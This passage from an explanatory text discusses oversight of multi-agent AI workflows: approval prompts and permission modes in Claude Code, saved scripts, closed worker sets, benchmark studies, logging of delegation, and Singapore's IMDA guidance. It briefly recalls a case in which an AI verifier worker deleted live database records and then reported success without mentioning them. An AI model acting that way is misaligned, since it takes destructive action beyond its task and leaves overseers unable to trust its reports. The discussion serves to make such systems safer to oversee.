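The engineers at the online shop could have fixed much more than the tools and the number of layers. A builder who fixes more in advance reads or writes more of the system before it runs, but the model is then less able to adapt to what it finds during the run. The table lists five arrangements, starting with the one that fixes the most in advance.

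| Arrangement | What the builder has seen before the run | What the model still decides | Flexibility lost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Fixed pipeline | Every step and prompt, except for material filled in during the run | How each worker carries out its step | Any step that nobody wrote in advance |
| Saved and reviewed script | The rules for creating workers, and the outline of each prompt | How each worker does its job, and sometimes what input the script receives | A new kind of task needs a new script and another review |
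| Fresh script, approved before the run | The script, if the person opens it | The whole plan, subject to a yes or no | The run waits for a person |
| Closed set of worker definitions | Each type's tools and standing instructions | How many workers to create, in what order and with what prompts | Jobs that suit none of the types |
| Open spawning within limits | The limits and the available tools | Nearly everything about the composition | Little, until the run reaches a limit |

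Suppose a logic reviewer traces a possible fault to an outside payment library. An agent that spawns freely can send a worker to read the library, but a fixed pipeline can do so only if an engineer thought to include that step. Otherwise, the possible fault goes into the report unchecked.

Builders can also specify every step in advance and still miss the danger. In the pipeline version of the database case, the engineers wrote the verifier's prompt themselves, and the verifier deleted the same records.

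### What a person approves in Claude Code

In the terminal, Claude Code lists a workflow's planned phases and lets the user start the run, cancel it or read the script. The user can also add a comment when accepting or declining, or open the script in their own editor. For a previously saved or installed workflow, the user can tell Claude Code to stop asking about it in the current project. According to Anthropic, that option does not appear for a script that Claude has just written for the current task. The desktop app shows a card with the workflow's name, its phases and a caution about token use.

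Whether anyone sees the prompt depends on the permission mode. Manual mode and the mode that accepts file edits automatically both show it before every run that the person has not exempted. Auto mode shows it only before the first run, and approving that run covers later launches whatever their scripts contain. With ultracode on, auto mode never shows it. The mode that bypasses permissions starts the run immediately. In a session that another program starts, nobody sees the prompt, but the harness still checks the launch against the session's permission rules, so the builder has to arrange approval in advance, for example with a rule that allows one saved workflow by name.

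Approving the phase names settles much less than approving the script. A phase name is a label that Claude writes, and it only groups workers in the progress display. The labels can be vague. The script's header lists them separately from the code that creates the workers, so it can also omit a phase that the code starts.

If the review in the database case had been a workflow, its phases might have been "Review" and "Verify". The name "Verify" could describe a worker that only reads the code or one that executes it. The engineer could have seen the outline of the verifier's prompt in the script, along with any loops that create more workers and any model the script names. But the prompt might have contained only an instruction to confirm each finding. To spot the danger, the engineer would have had to notice that nothing stopped the verifier from running code, and then ask what that code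 could reach.

The user can't give a workflow instructions while it is running, although a worker's request for permission can pause it. Anthropic advises people who want to sign off between stages to run each stage as its own workflow. The shop could have run the review first, read the findings, and then decided how to verify them.

### What saving a script fixes

A user who likes a run can save its script as a command. This fixes the order of the steps, the conditions for repeating them, and the wording of each prompt except for the parts the script fills in. The script can also fix the format of a worker's answer. The harness rejects answers in the wrong format, and the call fails after five invalid attempts, but a correctly formatted list with half the files missing still passes.

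If the user saves the script in the project's folder, everyone who copies the project gets it, and the team can review changes to it as they would any other code. They also need to check which file a command runs, because an engineer could review one script and run another. A project script takes priority over a personal one with the same name, and in a large project with several script folders, Claude Code runs the script nearest to the directory where the user is working.

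Two workers with identical prompts can still read different files, run different commands and reach different conclusions. The number of workers can change with the input, as in the login audit. The same script can also run on a different model next month unless a setting or the script itself fixes the model.

If a worker stops producing output for too long, Claude Code restarts it from the same prompt, up to five times. The new attempt has no transcript of the old one, but any files the old attempt changed stay changed. If a worker stalls halfway through adding sales tax to a price list, the restarted worker could add the tax to some items twice. Builders can reduce this risk by designing tasks that are safe to repeat.

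### Closing the set of workers

A closed set of definitions leaves the plan to the model but limits the kinds of worker it can use. The built-in general-purpose worker weakens this limit because it has every tool available to workers. Anthropic lets builders remove all the built-in types in sessions that another program starts. A call that names no type then fails because it can't default to the general-purpose worker. An administrator's definition also overrides a user's definition of the same name.

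But the set may not stay closed. Claude Code watches the folders that hold the definitions, detects a new or edited file within seconds, and uses it for the next delegation. An agent that can write to those folders could add a type during a run. A builder who relies on a closed set should block that write access.

When another program starts the session, a builder can also add text to the standing instructions of every worker except a fork, no matter how deeply the worker is nested. Like a warning in a project's instruction file, this text would have reached the third worker no matter what the logic worker wrote. But the worker might have ignored it, whereas a verifier without a shell could not have run the script, whatever its prompt said.

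### Fixed and model-written workflows compared

Fixing the workflow in advance doesn't necessarily make the results worse. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) spent about six weeks building fixed workflows by hand for 19 tasks, including financial questions, medical calculations and travel planning. They then gave the same model the same tools and let it choose each step as it went. Some of these tools were calls to a language model with a restricted context, much like predefined workers.

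The fixed workflows scored 0.64 on average, against 0.56 when the model chose the steps. They cost $0.70 per 100 examples instead of $1.66, and were cheaper on every task. The model-directed runs were also often fragile, because tool calls failed when the model wrote them incorrectly. But the fixed workflows scored higher on only 12 of the 19 tasks. They scored 0.75 against 0.32 on financial questions, and 0.90 against 0.97 on maths problems with tables.

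Part of the difference arises because the researchers tuned each fixed workflow on practice data but gave the model-directed version a default prompt. A fair cost comparison includes the weeks of engineering, which may not be worthwhile for a task that comes up twice a year.

A model can also write a workflow in advance for the builder to test and keep. Kumar and colleagues tried this on eight tasks. Their best version, which used tools that a model had also written, averaged 0.76, compared with 0.55 for the hand-built workflows. The 0.76 is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of five rounds using the same questions that produced the score. On three tasks, the model wrote ordinary programs that solved the problems without calling a language model, and some ran to hundreds of steps. Most of these programs worked on new examples, but a builder who looked only at the scores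 would not have known that the workflow bypassed the intended tools.

*DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system closer to Claude Code's workflows. A main agent wrote a JavaScript program for each of 688 questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and workers carried out the program. The researchers trained only the main agent. They compared the system with fixed workflows from AFlow, a method that automatically searches for a good workflow for a type of task. Every system used the same model, Qwen3.5-27B.

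| System | All 688 questions | Without HotpotQA (488 questions) |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Direct answer, no workers | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Model-written workflows, before training | 75.9% | 73.6% |
| Fixed workflows from AFlow | 76.5% | 88.5% |
| Model-written workflows, after training | 88.1% | 90.0% |

The right-hand column, calculated from the published scores, leaves out HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Only the model-written workflows could search the web on that set. Without it, the trained model's lead over the fixed workflows falls from 11.6 percentage points to 1.4, or seven questions. The fixed workflows were also at a disadvantage because the researchers reused published ones without searching for better ones for these tasks. The study is therefore weak evidence that model-written workflows beat fixed ones.

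It is better evidence that a model needs to learn how to organise workers. Before training, the model was less accurate when it wrote workflows than when it answered directly, on every dataset except HotpotQA. The share of its programs that passed earlier results to later workers with instructions to use them rose from 12.6% before training to 97.7% after. This is encouraging for anyone worried about warnings getting lost between workers, though the measure covers results, not warnings.

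Li and colleagues report that when the trained model could choose whether to write a workflow, it answered 47% of the questions directly. It used an average of 2.4 workers per question, compared with 4.2 when it had to write a workflow for every question, and was almost as accurate. They don't report the cost in money. Some tasks may need no workers. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) cites research by Tran and Kiela in which a single agent matched or beat several multi-agent arrangements given the same reasoning budget.

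Both comparisons mainly score answers, so they provide little evidence of how often a worker does damage while reaching a correct one, as the third worker did in the database case.

### Testing a sample of compositions

A builder who leaves the composition open can't inspect every possible tree, but can run the system many times and examine the trees that appear. Suppose the shop runs 300 independent test reviews on a practice copy of its data. The engineers decide beforehand that a composition is harmful if any worker runs code that would delete live records, and they find no harmful compositions in the 300 reviews.

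If the true rate of harmful compositions is *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The engineers can therefore put the upper bound at about 1%. That may not be low enough, since a rate of 1% would mean about 50 harmful runs in 5,000 reviews. A system that goes wrong once in a thousand runs would pass this test about 74% of the time. The shop would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower the bound to 0.1%.

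The bound holds only if real use resembles the tests. Repeating one request 300 times shows how much the composition varies for that request, but not for others. The sample also goes out of date when the model, the tools or the vendor's defaults change, as Claude Code's default depth did twice in late July 2026.

### Records of who spawned whom

After a harmful run, investigators need to know which agent created each worker, what prompt and standing instructions it received, which tools it had, and what it did with them. The harness should log this information, because a worker's own report can leave things out. The third worker, for example, reported that it had confirmed the finding but did not mention the records.

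Current products supply parts of such a record. In OpenAI's Responses API, a worker's name shows its place in the tree, so "/root/reviewer/tester" is a tester that the reviewer created. The delegation prompt is encrypted, but if a worker uses a tool the developer supplied, the developer's program runs the call and can log which worker made it. Claude Code saves the script of every workflow run to a file.

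When a worker is created, OpenClaw records the worker's role and what it may control. But the current depth setting overrides this record, so a worker can gain or lose the ability to spawn others if someone later changes the setting. An investigator would need the history of the settings as well as this record.

In the database case, a full record would be good evidence that the logic worker wrote the third worker's prompt and that the engineers gave that worker its shell.

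The record could not show why the model wrote the prompt. The cause might have been the model maker's training, a line in the shop's standing instructions, or chance. The engineers could investigate by repeating the run many times with and without that line. The record also wouldn't show what the engineers had in mind when they granted the permission. Saved scripts have a similar problem, because a project's history may list the engineer who added the file even if Claude wrote every line and the engineer never read it.

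### What Singapore asks of builders

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued guidance on many of these choices in January 2026. It is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks them to do four things:

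1. Limit the risks in advance. Builders should choose suitable tasks, give agents only the tools and data they need, and run risky work such as code execution in a contained environment. Where a task follows a known process, the agent should follow a set procedure and not define every step itself.
2. Keep people accountable. Organisations should assign responsibilities to specific teams and require human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions.
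3. Test and monitor. Builders should check whether agents complete tasks, follow policy and use tools correctly, then release them gradually and keep watching them.
4. Inform and train users, so that they know what an agent can do and what they are responsible for themselves.

IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not work well when agents create subagents that create more subagents. For now, it recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked where necessary to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and recording each delegation of authority. People should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

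IMDA also wants approval requests to be short and easy to understand, because people who see too many alerts stop reading them carefully. But a short request makes it hard to review a workflow properly. A list of phases reveals little, and the more detailed script takes time and some programming knowledge to read. IMDA suggests that for complex plans it may be more useful to let the person edit the plan before the agent starts, which Claude Code's users can do by editing the script.

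IMDA gives permanent deletion of data as an example of an action that needs approval. In the database case, such a rule would have worked only if the harness had detected that running a test file would delete something. The advice to run code in a contained environment would have been more useful, provided the environment had no connection to the live database.

In a revised version published in May, IMDA adds that some tasks are better suited to deterministic workflows than to agents. It also warns that testing agents one at a time cannot predict everything they will do together, which is a reason to test whole compositions. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the government released a starter kit in October for checking which tools agents use, what data they access and what decisions they make.

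The May version describes how Dayos, a company that automates office software, varies its agent's freedom with the task. Dayos scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix that an engineer has to approve. The shop could divide its code reviews in the same way, letting the model create any number of workers to read code but requiring a reviewed script for any worker that runs code.
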